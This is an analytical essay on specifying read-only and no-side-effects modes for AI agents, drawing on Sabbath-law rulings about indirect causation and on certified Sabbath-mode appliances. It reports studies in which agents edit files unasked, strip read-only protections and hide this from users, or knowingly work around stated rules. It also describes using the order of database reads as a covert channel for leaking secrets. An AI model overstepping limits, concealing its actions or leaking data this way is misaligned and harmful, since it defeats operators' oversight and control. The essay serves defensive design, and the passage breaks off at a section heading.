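# Read-only and no-side-effects modes for AI agents, and what Sabbath-compliant devices show about specifying them

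## Background: Sabbath law, Sabbath devices and restricted modes for agents

Suppose an operator tells an AI agent to investigate a failing server "and change nothing". This clearly allows the agent to read the error logs and forbids it to restart the server. But the instruction doesn't settle whether the agent may take other steps that a thorough investigation involves. A diagnostic program may leave a temporary file behind, a test request may add a line to the log being studied, and a support ticket may wake an engineer.

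A restricted mode limits an agent to a set of permitted actions until someone ends the mode. In a read-only mode, the agent may retrieve information but may not change stored data or systems. A no-side-effects mode is stricter, because the agent's run may not affect anything outside a stated boundary, apart from listed exceptions. For example, a read-only mode could allow a burst of test queries that slows a server for its other users, but a no-side-effects mode would not.

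Jewish law has a much older version of the problem. Observant Jews refrain from certain kinds of work on the Sabbath, from sundown on Friday to nightfall on Saturday, and rabbis have argued for many centuries over which results count as a person's doing when they are delayed, accidental or indirect. Since the 1960s, engineers have designed ovens, telephones and elevators to follow the resulting rulings. This work dealt with people and appliances, and the analogy to AI agents comes from outside it.

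### Agents and tool calls

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model that receives an objective and a set of tools, then plans and acts by itself until it reaches the objective. The model alone produces only text. To affect anything else, it makes a tool call, which is a request to a program that reads or changes something for it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer specifies which operations are available and what their inputs look like. The model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation for the model to read. On the failing server, one call might fetch the last 200 lines of a log, the next might list the running processes, and a third might restart one of them.

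Because of this division of labour, developers can use instructions to make the model less likely to request a change, and they can also have the software around the model refuse to carry it out. Engineers call that software the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that supplies constraints and control points, including isolated environments, permissions and gates where a human must approve an action. Several agent products already offer a read-only mode that relies on instructions, the harness or both.

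A restricted mode is useful even though an operator can ask for an investigation and not a repair, because agents often do more than users ask. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two damaging cases. A Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025, and a Cursor agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup on the same volume. The paper also measures how often agents overstep on harmless tasks, such as tidying a directory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not say what the user consented to, and in none when it did. The harness also mattered. Across four products, the one that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, and the three more permissive ones in 5.4% to 27.7%.

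An agent can change files even when the user only asks a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model play the user and simulate the tools' outputs. In one test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra edited, created or deleted files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 31. When asked how feasible a feature was, DeepSeek's model built it. These counts include some trivial edits. A human reviewer checked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or notes. An instruction to "change nothing" doesn't specify whether editing a comment counts as a change.

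### The 39 melakhot

The Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, forbids *melakha* on the Sabbath. The word is usually translated as "work", but Peninei Halakha's *The Principles of the Melakhot*, part of a modern code by Rabbi Eliezer Melamed, explains that it means creative work of the kind that went into building the Tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary in the desert. The effort an act takes does not determine whether it is melakha. Moving tables and chairs around a room is not melakha, however tiring, and neither is opening a window. Carrying a needle from a private house into a public street is melakha, as is fitting a window to its hinges, even if it takes no strength.

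The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, lists 39 of these labours, or "forty less one" in Schwartz's (2008) translation, *Mishnah Shabbat 7:2*. Eleven are steps in making bread, from sowing to baking. Thirteen concern cloth, from shearing the wool to sewing and tearing, and nine run from trapping an animal through tanning its hide to writing and erasing. The last six are building, demolishing, extinguishing a fire, lighting one, applying the finishing touch, and carrying between a private and a public place.

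Each category of forbidden work also includes activities that resemble it, and the Torah forbids those just as firmly. This is how a list based on ancient crafts applies to modern kitchen appliances. In Peninei Halakha's *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*, switching on an electric mixer counts as kneading, because the person who presses the button is considered to have done what the appliance does.

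### Biblical and rabbinic prohibitions

An act that looks like melakha breaks biblical law only if it meets certain conditions, which Melamed summarizes in *Defining a Prohibition as Biblical or Rabbinic*: the result must last, the act must be constructive, and the person must do it in the usual way. Writing with an ordinary pen meets all three, but writing with ink that soon disappears fails the first, and writing with the wrong hand fails the third.

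As a safeguard, the Sages, the rabbis of antiquity, also forbade most acts that fall short of the biblical standard. They reasoned that someone who could do all his work left-handed would never actually rest. They also forbade behaviour that might lead to melakha, such as playing a musical instrument, because the player might be tempted to repair it. Melamed treats *grama*, or indirect causation, as a lesser rabbinic prohibition that is set aside in exceptional circumstances.

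Peninei Halakha states that one must be strict when in doubt about a Torah prohibition but may be lenient when in doubt about a rabbinic one. A specification for agents could likewise require an agent to hold back when it is unclear whether a command deletes customer data, but let it go ahead when it is unclear whether reading a file updates the record of when someone last opened it. The rabbinic criteria for sorting grave from minor acts would transfer much less well. A thirty-second outage is a lesser matter by Melamed's conditions because it is temporary and destructive, yet it is precisely what the operator of a struggling server wants to avoid.

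### Who decides

The Sanhedrin, a court of 71 members, once made enactments that bound the entire Jewish people. According to Peninei Halakha, it functioned until some time after the destruction of the Second Temple in 70 CE. The academies of Babylonia later served as a centre of authority, but Aish's *The Rules of Jewish Law* says that no formally acknowledged centre remained after they closed. Written codes filled part of the gap, above all the *Shulchan Aruch* of Joseph Caro (1488–1575). But new questions still go to individual rabbis, who may answer them differently.

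Electricity was such a question. Broyde and Jachter (1991) pointed out that neither the Talmud nor the medieval authorities offer a direct precedent. Peninei Halakha treats switching on an incandescent bulb as lighting a fire, because the filament glows. For a fan or a telephone, which has no such filament, the rabbis split:

| Authority | What switching on the device amounts to | Level of prohibition |
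|---|---|---|
| Rav Kook | Lighting a fire, since what defines fire is its power to light, heat and drive things | Biblical |
| Ḥazon Ish | Building, since closing the circuit makes an implement | Biblical |
| Rabbis Auerbach and Waldenberg | None of the 39 melakhot | Rabbinic |

The choice of theory also affects the rules for using a device that is already on. Increasing the current in a running device breaks a biblical prohibition by Rav Kook's reasoning, but not by the Ḥazon Ish's, because nobody has built anything new. Two rabbis can therefore agree that a person may not turn on a telephone but disagree about speaking into one that is already on.

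Although the dispute is unresolved, the code advises treating electricity as biblically forbidden by default, and relying on the lenient view in times of need when there are further reasons for leniency. Other bodies rule for their own communities. According to Nevins's *Electricity and Shabbat*, the law committee of the Conservative movement, a non-Orthodox branch of Judaism, voted on 31 May 2012 to approve his ruling on electrical and electronic devices.

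### The institutes, the certifier and Sabbath mode

Three organisations do much of the work of turning such rulings into hardware. The Institute for Science and Halacha, founded in 1965, is based in Jerusalem. Ynetnews profiled it when Rabbi Levi Yitzchak Halperin was its director. According to the encyclopedia article *Technology and Halakhah*, the institute's engineers needed more precise definitions of "work" and "causation" than the tradition had supplied. Halperin published a monograph on the subject in 1977.

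At the Zomet Institute, rabbis who decide questions of Jewish law work with technology experts to develop, approve and produce adapted devices. Its founder, Yisrael Rosen, was a rabbi and an engineer, as Shahmoon reported in the *Jerusalem Post*. Hospitals and security services are among the institute's main users. STAR-K, a nonprofit kosher certifier in Baltimore chartered in 1947, certifies appliances as well as food. Jewish law has no supreme authority, but within STAR-K, Rabbi Moshe Heinemann has sole responsibility for kosher decisions.

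The certifier STAR-K helped create Sabbath mode, the feature most people think of when they hear of Sabbath technology. The mode disables automatic responses that an appliance's users may not even notice triggering. For example, opening a refrigerator door normally turns on a light, so a person who opens it on the Sabbath has switched on a lamp. STAR-K's *Sabbath Mode and Sabbath Compliant Appliances* traces the name to a 1997 project in which Whirlpool asked STAR-K to help modify its ovens; a patent followed in 1998. Normal use of a certified oven doesn't trigger any lights, displays, tones or fans, though on some models the owner must first unscrew the bulb or leave it on throughout. The mode also disables the oven's automatic twelve-hour shutoff. On a General Electric refrigerator, according to 99% Invisible's *Sabbath Mode*, the setting disables the interior light, the display, the alarms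 and the ice and water dispensers.

A Sabbath mode removes certain effects that its designers thought of, and users remain responsible for keeping the rest of Sabbath law. STAR-K warns buyers that the name suggests more than the mode does. The mode does not permit anyone to turn the oven on or off during the Sabbath, or to use it at will.

Approval of a device also may not carry over to a later model. *Technology and Halakhah* notes that small changes to a device's internal parts can produce a transgression that the earlier model did not, and it criticizes rabbinic rulings that omit the manufacturer, the brand or a detailed description of the instrument. Software changes faster than ovens do, and an update may cause a tool that only read data to also save a copy of every query. A judgment that a tool is read-only therefore needs to include the version number.

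### Restraining a person and restraining a machine

Sabbath law restrains people, and engineers alter devices to fit it. The main difficulty in comparing these devices with AI agents is that a restricted mode restrains the agent itself, which can search for other ways to reach its goal.

Jewish law forbids a Jew to do constructive work on the Sabbath, but it does not forbid the work itself from taking place. *Technology and Halakhah* says the emphasis is "on the person who performs the action", so a timer set on Friday may turn lights on and off. A timer, or an oven with its display disabled, can't search for a way around the restriction. People do look for permitted ways to get things done, and the institutes exist to find them, but they search openly and in advance, and a rabbi rules on the result before anyone relies on it. An agent searches during the task, often within seconds, and nobody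 rules on what it finds unless the harness intervenes.

Lim and Neo also saw this search in a test where the agent had to edit a file and the system refused because the file was read-only. Depending on the model, the agent tried to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to restore its own write permission, failed, found a second protection on the file, removed that as well and finished the job without mentioning it to the user. One could defend this as repairing an apparent fault, since nobody had said that the lock was deliberate.

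The researchers reran the sessions with an explicit rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke this rule, but Kimi K3 did in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote in its reasoning that the rule was "a hard constraint", then concluded "I need to work around it". In another, it unlocked the file, reread the rule, left the file unedited, and put the new code in a different, unprotected file. It is hard to say whether using the other file complied with the rule or circumvented it, and Sabbath law raises the same kind of question about workarounds.

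Models violate limits more often under stronger pressure. When they could reach the goal only by crossing a stated limit, the eight models that Caldwell and colleagues tested crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. This is best read as an upper bound, since most real tasks can be completed in some permitted way. An oven never tries to get around its Sabbath mode, but an agent may try to get around its restrictions, so a list of disabled features is unlikely to be enough for an agent.

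Engineers can take from the Sabbath literature distinctions that people have already tested on difficult cases, such as the distinction between a result someone intends and a result that inevitably accompanies it. The disputes are also useful. When scholars who accept the same rule have disagreed for decades about a switch or an elevator, the rule's wording probably doesn't settle the case, and anyone writing a similar rule for an agent should settle it explicitly.

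The Sabbath literature has no authority over engineering, though. A ruling that a delayed switch is permissible rests on religious grounds, so it is not evidence that a delayed write to a database is safe. The goals also differ. A Sabbath device can succeed even if the water gets hot, as long as the person is not the one heating it. The operator of the failing server wants the server left as it was, so the agent must not change a configuration file, even indirectly.

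## What counts as an external effect

An agent can't follow an instruction to "change nothing", and nobody can check whether it did, until someone defines what counts as a change. The dispute over switching on a fan on the Sabbath shows that people can agree on a rule but disagree about which effect it forbids.

### Seven reasons not to switch on a fan

Broyde and Jachter list seven reasons that authorities have given for forbidding appliances that produce no light or heat. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, whose *Minchat Shlomo* examines the question at length, rejected all but the last:

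| What switching on might do | The argument | Auerbach's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Create something new | The Sages forbade putting a new scent into clothes, and a current is also new | People start and stop currents all day, and the Sages banned only a few specific creations |
| Build | Closing a circuit turns a useless wire into a working one | A circuit made to open and close is like a door, and closing a door is not building |
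| Finish a product | An appliance is useless until current reaches it | A finishing act must be permanent or take great effort |
| Make sparks | Switches spark, and the Sages forbade striking sparks | Nobody intends the sparks, they may not occur, and they are too small to feel |
| Burn fuel at the power station | Extra demand makes the station burn more | The link is indirect, and the extra burning is unlikely |
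| Heat a wire | Heating metal beyond what a hand can bear counts as cooking | Metal "cooks" only if it glows and someone means to soften it |
| Break with custom | Observant Jews have always refrained, and rabbis approved | He accepted this reason |

Auerbach concluded that a fan is permissible in theory, but he declined to allow one without great need, partly because he feared people would go on to switch on incandescent bulbs.

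The reasons lead to the same ruling on the fan, but they place the effect in the circuit, in the gap of a switch, or at a distant power station. When the hardware changes, they lead to different rulings. Sparkless switches and solid-state electronics have made the arguments about sparks and hot wires moot for many appliances, as Broyde and Jachter point out, but the argument about building still applies. Rules for an agent's restricted mode could diverge in the same way. A rule against writing to disk and a rule against altering a service forbid much the same things while the service keeps its data on disk. If an engineer moves the data into memory, an agent could alter the service without writing to disk.

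The power station is the closest of these cases to an agent's situation, because the effect is remote, tiny and combined with everyone else's. Auerbach replied first that the person causes the burning only indirectly. His second reply was that someone elsewhere has probably switched off an appliance at the same moment, so the station need not produce more. His third was that non-Jews run the stations outside Israel, so the person would at most be directing a non-Jew to do the work, which only rabbinic law forbids.

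The reply about the other appliance works only if an effect is measured against the moment before. If a neighbour's lamp goes off just as the fan comes on, the station burns as much fuel as it did a moment earlier, but slightly more than it would have if the fan had stayed off. The comparison with the moment before may be enough for Auerbach's question, which was whether a person inevitably causes a fire to burn more. Someone who wants to know what difference an agent made needs to compare the result with what would have happened anyway.

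### Starting a current and increasing one

Speaking into a telephone that is already on only increases a current, and Auerbach saw nothing wrong with that in a device without a heating element or glowing filament. Broyde and Jachter argue that even his opponents should agree. Rabbi Yitzchak Schmelkes based his theory about creating something new on the ban on scenting clothes, and many authorities allow strengthening a scent that a garment already has.

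Rabbis Yitzchak Yaakov Weiss and Binyamin Yehoshua Silber disagreed with Auerbach. Not everyone accepts the leniency about scents, and the extra current is often what makes the desired activity possible. In that case it resembles adding a second, different scent, which everyone forbids. The answer matters to anyone who speaks to a person wearing a hearing aid or rides an escalator on the Sabbath. Most authorities appear to side with Auerbach.

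For agents, I think Weiss and Silber's objection is the more useful side of this dispute, though neither was discussing software. Almost every program an agent contacts is already running. A request to a mail server adds only a little to its work, but the result may be an email to 4,000 customers. A mode that stopped an agent from starting programs but let it add work to running ones would therefore forbid very little.

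### The certifier's list

STAR-K does not need to settle which theory is right, because its criterion for an oven is a list of outputs that normal use must not change. The list includes lights, displays, icons, tones, fans and solenoids, the electromagnets that work valves and latches. An engineer can check each item on a bench. Samsung describes the mode on its refrigerators similarly. For 85 hours, the panel and lights do not respond to any input, including button presses and door openings, while the cooling continues.

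One of STAR-K's requirements for refrigerators is a general rule rather than a list. Nothing the household does may affect when the defrosting heater comes on. Many manufacturers time this heater by how often and how long people open the door, but in a certified refrigerator it runs on clock time alone. STAR-K does not apply the rule to every part. Opening the door can still make the compressor start sooner, though only after a built-in delay.

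Lists work well for ovens because an oven has few outputs and the manufacturer knows all of them, but new outputs still appear. STAR-K now recommends that people who control an appliance by phone disconnect the app or switch off the phone before the Sabbath, since the two may otherwise communicate.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the writes the user has authorized. Any other successful write counts as collateral damage, apart from a small allowance for bookkeeping. For example, an agent may reply to a customer about an outage but may not also comment on the linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorized write, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5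 Plus.

Reads don't affect the score. That is reasonable for a benchmark about overstepping in an office, but it means an agent could read every message in the mailbox and still get a perfect score.

### A definition for agents

The boundary separates what the agent may change freely, such as its own scratch space, from everything else. An external effect is a difference outside the boundary that would not exist if the agent had done nothing. To make this a condition that a mode can meet or fail, we must also specify who might notice the difference.

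Let O be a set of observers, such as the server's users, its other administrators and the company that hosts it. Let V(r) be everything O can observe during and after a run r, and let V(∅) be what O would have observed had the agent done nothing, with all other outside events the same. Finally, let m be an operation that removes a list of permitted residues, such as log lines in a fixed format and charges below a spending limit. The mode has no side effects for O if, for every run r that the mode permits,

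m(V(r)) = m(V(∅)).

The condition covers every permitted run, so a test can refute it but cannot prove it. Proof has to come from how the system is built. V(∅) is a course of events that nobody observes, so testers have to approximate it, for instance by running a copy of the server without the agent.

"Everything O can observe" includes how fast the server responds and what happens throughout the period, not just the state at the end. If the agent deletes a file and restores it ten seconds later, the final state is the same, but a user who tries to open the file in between gets an error.

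What counts as an external effect depends largely on who is in O. A leftover temporary file has no effect if O contains only customers, but it does if O includes the next administrator, who can see the file. Leaving someone out of O means deciding that differences only that person can see do not matter, so the operator should choose O deliberately.

The definition must list one exception: the agent's report to the operator, together with whatever the operator freely decides to do about it. If the agent reports that the disk is full and an engineer then deletes old backups, customers may notice a difference that would not have existed had the agent done nothing. Read literally, the definition would forbid any investigation that turned out to be useful. The rule still applies to messages to anyone else.

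### Noninterference

The definition adapts noninterference, a property from computer security. A program has this property if changing its secret inputs never changes what an observer without clearance can see. STAR-K's defrosting rule has the same form, with the door openings as the secret input and the heater as the visible output. In the definition for agents, the secret input is the agent's entire run.

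Security engineers usually pursue this goal by labelling data. *Flowsh* (2026), which presents a command-line shell for agents, describes the standard method. The system labels each input, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks every tool call against them before running it. A label can be a set of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dov may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

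Such systems can provide real guarantees. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports machine-checked noninterference results for one design, although they hold only within that design's formal model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) rejects full noninterference as too restrictive, because once an agent had called a tool that might read something secret, it could call almost no tool that might write somewhere public. The paper instead uses a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from copying secret data into a public place but does not stop an onlooker from drawing conclusions from the sequence of tool calls. For example, if an agent reads a patient's file and then looks up the opening hours of an oncology clinic, an onlooker could infer that the patient may have cancer, even though the agent copied nothing from the file.

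Labels also tend to spread. A summary inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it, and so does anything written from the summary. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" in different systems. The loss of usefulness depended heavily on how the components were connected, with rank correlations of up to 0.96. The number of components and the distribution of tools among them also mattered. A mode that cuts an agent off from the outside avoids most of this problem because it has no public outputs to protect, but the problem returns when the agent has to read something from outside.

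### Safe requests and read-only functions

For decades, the web has had its own definition of harmless reading, based on what the client requests. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, calls a type of request "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, the request a browser sends to fetch a page, is safe in this sense. The server will still usually add a line to its access log, and the log may eventually fill the disk and crash the server. Following an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. Under the standard, these effects don't make the request unsafe, because the client didn't request them and "cannot be held accountable" for them.

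This rule assigns responsibility, which suits its purpose of letting search engines and browsers fetch pages automatically without risking harm. If a site's owner creates an address ending in "page?do=delete" that deletes the page, the owner must prevent safe requests from triggering the deletion. Otherwise a crawler that follows every link will wipe the site.

The rule fits an agent less well than a crawler, because an agent can read "do=delete" and work out what will happen. If it then sends the GET request in order to delete the page, it has requested the deletion in every ordinary sense. How far foreseeing a result makes someone responsible for it is also a central question in Sabbath law, discussed in the section on unintended but inevitable effects. For the operator of a server that crashes because its log is full, the crash matters more than who is accountable for it.

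Developers of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can define "read-only" by what the code does. Algorand's *Add `read-only` annotation to ABI methods* defines a read-only function as "a function with no side-effects". Such a function should not modify stored state, issue transactions, or call any function that isn't read-only. Without the last condition, a function could modify state by calling another function that does. The definition is meant to let a node, one of the computers that maintain the blockchain, run the function without broadcasting a transaction to the others.

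Algorand can treat "read-only" and "no side effects" as the same thing because a node that broadcasts nothing leaves everyone else's view of the blockchain unchanged. The node's owner can still see which function someone called and when. The two terms are therefore equivalent only for some observers, so the definition for agents names the observers.

### Choosing a baseline

Doing nothing is only one possible baseline against which to compare the agent's run. Researchers explored others in the late 2010s with simple agents that learned from rewards in small grid worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduced the agent's reward according to how far the world had moved from a baseline, and found that the obvious baselines encouraged strange behaviour.

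One possible baseline is the state of the world at the start. In one of their grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. With the same baseline, the agent on the failing server would be penalized for logs that grow by themselves, which would give it a reason to stop them.

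Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted solves this but creates another problem. In a second grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescue counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed.

The researchers therefore compared each action with doing nothing for that one step. This removes the incentive to smash the vase, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is already on its way to breaking by the next comparison, so the breakage isn't counted as an effect. Krakovna and colleagues corrected for this by projecting what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases.

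For a restricted mode, the whole-run comparison seems the best of the three. It can give an agent an incentive to undo a rescue because the agent is rewarded for an outcome and then penalized for it, but a read-only investigation should have no such outcomes. A step-by-step comparison would need reliable forecasts to catch a job that the agent schedules for the following night.

Measuring the distance from the baseline is a separate choice. Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed, is the average loss, over all possible states of the world, in how easily the agent can still reach each one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

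Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its actual task and λ sets how cautious it is. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that dodges a shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of the grids.

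Delay was a weakness here too. In one test, the agent had two steps to disable its off-switch. The penalty for disabling it immediately should have been about 250 points before scaling, but it was 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next. Projecting the consequences further ahead fixed this.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later papers have built on the second. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled it up to large simulated worlds with a single random goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and ranked it fourth of five objectives, above only the task itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted it to language-model agents by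 replacing the Q-values with scores from several overseers and adjusting λ during use to keep violations near a chosen rate.

An agent will accept a penalty of this kind if it gains enough by doing so. Krakovna and colleagues intended this, since an agent asked for an omelette has to break eggs. But an operator who says "change nothing" does not want a restart, even if it would lead to a better diagnosis. A restricted mode can take its baseline from this research, but it needs a fixed limit on side effects instead of a penalty.

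### Reading 200 records

Suppose a manufacturer is considering buying one of its suppliers and asks an agent, in a restricted mode, to study the candidates. The agent retrieves 200 company records from a commercial database that charges $0.10 for each. No record changes, but the manufacturer now owes $20, and the database company has logged which firms its customer looked at, in what order and when.

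| Test | Verdict on the 200 reads |
|---|---|
| Safe request, as in RFC 9110 | Passes: the agent asked only for information |
| Authorized writes, as in SABench | Passes: reads do not count |
| Read-only function, as defined by Algorand | Fails if the log and the bill are part of the stored state |
| No side effects for the 200 firms | Passes, provided the database company tells them nothing |
| No side effects for the database company | Fails, unless the log lines and the charge are listed residues |

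Listing the log lines as a residue makes the run compliant, but the database company can still read them. An attentive employee who saw forty lookups of battery makers in one afternoon, followed by six of a single firm's directors, could infer a good deal about the planned purchase, so the agent has disclosed information just by reading.

A misbehaving agent, or one following instructions that an attacker has planted in a record, could send much more. Even if the mode fixes which 200 records the agent may read, the agent can choose among 200! possible orders, so the log can carry up to log₂(200!) ≈ 1,245 bits, or about 155 characters of ordinary text. That is enough for several passwords. Search requests can carry even more, because the agent writes them itself. Fielding warns that search terms placed in a web address may expose sensitive data. A proposed request type called QUERY would carry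 them in the body of the request and still count as safe. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) notes, however, that a server may create new web resources while answering a QUERY request. The proposal was still a draft in June (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, *The HTTP QUERY Method*, 2026). Moving the search terms out of the address hides them from some onlookers, but the server still receives all of them.

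The operator can close this channel by fixing the list, the order and the pace before the agent sees anything confidential. The log then looks the same whatever the agent has learned, and shows only that somebody wanted those 200 records. But the agent can't follow leads. If record 12 mentions a parent company that isn't on the list, the agent has to stop and ask. If the owner sells copies of the whole database, searching a local copy would avoid both problems.

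It would be convenient to let the agent judge which reads have consequences. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested something close to this. Zhang points out that some observations have effects: a read receipt tells the sender that someone has opened the message, and some laboratory tests use up the sample. In the experiment's stories, an agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change the past, but whatever it had read became fixed. In one story, a dance troupe has probably left its golden dragon head behind. An agent that reads the notice saying which gate to use, then goes back and loads the head onto the van, succeeds. If it also looks at a photo of the hall before going back, its chance of success falls from 100% to 30%, because if the photo shows the head on its stand, the agent can no longer move it.

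In the 30 stories with a trap of this kind, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. The last three seemed to understand the rule, since after reading the record they usually gave up on the blocked change or attempted it while saying it would fail, but they didn't apply the rule before reading the record. A general reminder in the instructions removed between a third and a half of their harmful reads. Attaching the same reminder to every record cut the rates to between 1% and 6%, and the models still read the records they needed.

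The time-travel scenario is very different from a company database, and it stated the rule about reading outright, which rarely happens in real work. If anything, the explicit rule makes the result more worrying for unannounced consequences such as an access log. Zhang suggests that warnings may work better in each tool's description than in the general instructions, but did not test this. He also cites another benchmark in which hints about effects in tool documentation made no measurable difference. Until there is better evidence, the operator should decide in advance which sources the agent may read and who will be able to see it reading them.

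## Indirect causation: four accounts of when a result is not one's own doing

If an external effect is any difference that would not exist had the agent done nothing, it doesn't matter how the agent caused it. It does matter in Sabbath law, because the biblical command forbids a person to do melakha but not to cause it indirectly. Rabbis have therefore had to distinguish doing from indirectly causing, and they started from two ancient rulings that seem to conflict.

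### The water jars and the wind

Putting out a fire is melakha. Yet the Mishnah, as translated in Hadran's *Shabbat 120*, lets people block a fire's path on the Sabbath with any vessels, including new clay jars full of water, which burst when the flames reach them and put the fire out. The Talmud, which records later rabbinic debate about the Mishnah, bases this on the wording of the commandment, "you shall not perform any labor", which it takes to forbid performing the labour but not causing it indirectly. Rabbi Yosei accepted this principle, by the Talmud's account, but still forbade the water jars. He feared that someone frantic about his property, if allowed to put the fire out indirectly, would go on to do it directly.

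Winnowing is one of the 39 melakhot, though it seems just as indirect. A farmer tosses threshed grain into the air, and the wind separates out the chaff.

The Talmud takes up this puzzle while discussing damage by fire. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 60*, a man fans a flame while the wind is also blowing, and the fire spreads. He owes nothing if his fanning alone would not have been enough to spread it. The rabbis ask why someone who winnows on the Sabbath is guilty, then, since he also needs the wind. Three of them answer by supposing different facts about the fire. Abaye, for instance, supposes that the man fanned from one side and the wind blew from the other. Rav Ashi answers that Sabbath law forbids planned, constructive work, so it matters that the winnower achieves his purpose, while the law of damages exempts people who cause harm only indirectly.

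Rav Ashi's answer explains why Sabbath law is stricter with the winnower than the law of damages is with the man with the flame. It doesn't explain why Sabbath law is more lenient with the person who sets out jars, who also planned a result and got it. According to The Jewish Link's *How Kosher Is the Kosher Switch?*, some early authorities forbade all indirect causation except where the Talmud explicitly permits it, and others permitted it except where the Talmud explicitly forbids it. In the sixteenth century, Rabbi Moses Isserles allowed it only in cases of great need but didn't define what counts as indirect. Later authorities developed four accounts of what makes a result indirect.

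### Four ways to tell the cases apart

| What makes a result indirect | Water jars | Winnowing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between the act and the result | The jars burst only when the fire reaches them | The wind takes the chaff at once |
| Uncertainty about whether the result will follow | The fire may die down or turn aside | In a steady wind, the chaff will fly |
| An unusual manner of doing the work | People normally pour water on a fire | Farmers normally winnow with the wind |
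| A force that is not yet at work | The fire has not reached the jars | The wind is already blowing |

Each account gives the right answer in both cases, so one has to look at other cases to choose between them.

Cooking is a problem for the delay account. A stew may need an hour over the fire, yet the person who puts it there has done melakha. Melamed, in Peninei Halakha's *Grama*, uses delay as a test, treating a result that follows at once as direct and one that comes some time later as indirect. But he adds that the delay makes no difference if people normally do the work that way on weekdays. One could defend the delay account by saying that the stew starts to heat immediately. The test would then depend on when the process begins, which brings the account close to the one about absent forces.

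The Jewish Link lists many authorities who hold that an indirect act must be an unusual one, including Rabbis Chaim Ozer Grodzinski, Eliezer Waldenberg, Yechezkel Abramsky, Nachum Rabinovich and, reportedly, Yosef Shalom Elyashiv. Auerbach argued for this view in his 1935 study of electricity and in later rulings. A manuscript published after his death seems to contradict it, though his son insists he never changed his mind. The Jewish Link names no authority who relies on delay alone or on uncertainty alone.

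This account explains why cooking counts as direct. Maryles, in *Performing a Melachah Indirectly on Shabbos (Grama)*, reports the Ḥazon Ish's explanation that a cook only exposes food to heat, but that this is how people cook. The account also covers the ordinary light switch. In 1903, Rabbi Yechiel Michel Epstein argued that flipping a switch turns on the light only indirectly, but Grodzinski and Auerbach both concluded that it is a direct act, and most later authorities agreed. A drawback of the account is that an indirect method becomes direct if enough people adopt it that it becomes the normal way of doing something.

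According to Rabbi Hershel Schachter, Rabbi Joseph B. Soloveitchik held that a result is indirect only if the force that completes it is not yet in motion when the person acts. This fits a ruling Maryles cites that pouring kernels into a running mill is a direct act of grinding. The account fits the jars less clearly, because the fire was already burning when people set them out. It fits only if the relevant force is the fire once it reaches the jars, not the fire in general.

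Responsibility also depends on distance. A person who opens a dam is responsible for what the first rush of water does nearby, while the later or more distant flow counts as indirect. Melamed notes that the same test can decide whether meat is kosher. If released water turns a wheel that drives a slaughtering knife, the slaughter is valid only if the first rush did it, because a person has to perform the slaughter, so here he wants the act to count as his own. Maryles adds that the Ḥazon Ish thought a person might be responsible for the later flow as well under Sabbath law. The point at which the water stops being someone's act may therefore depend on which law applies.

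### The sun that has not yet risen

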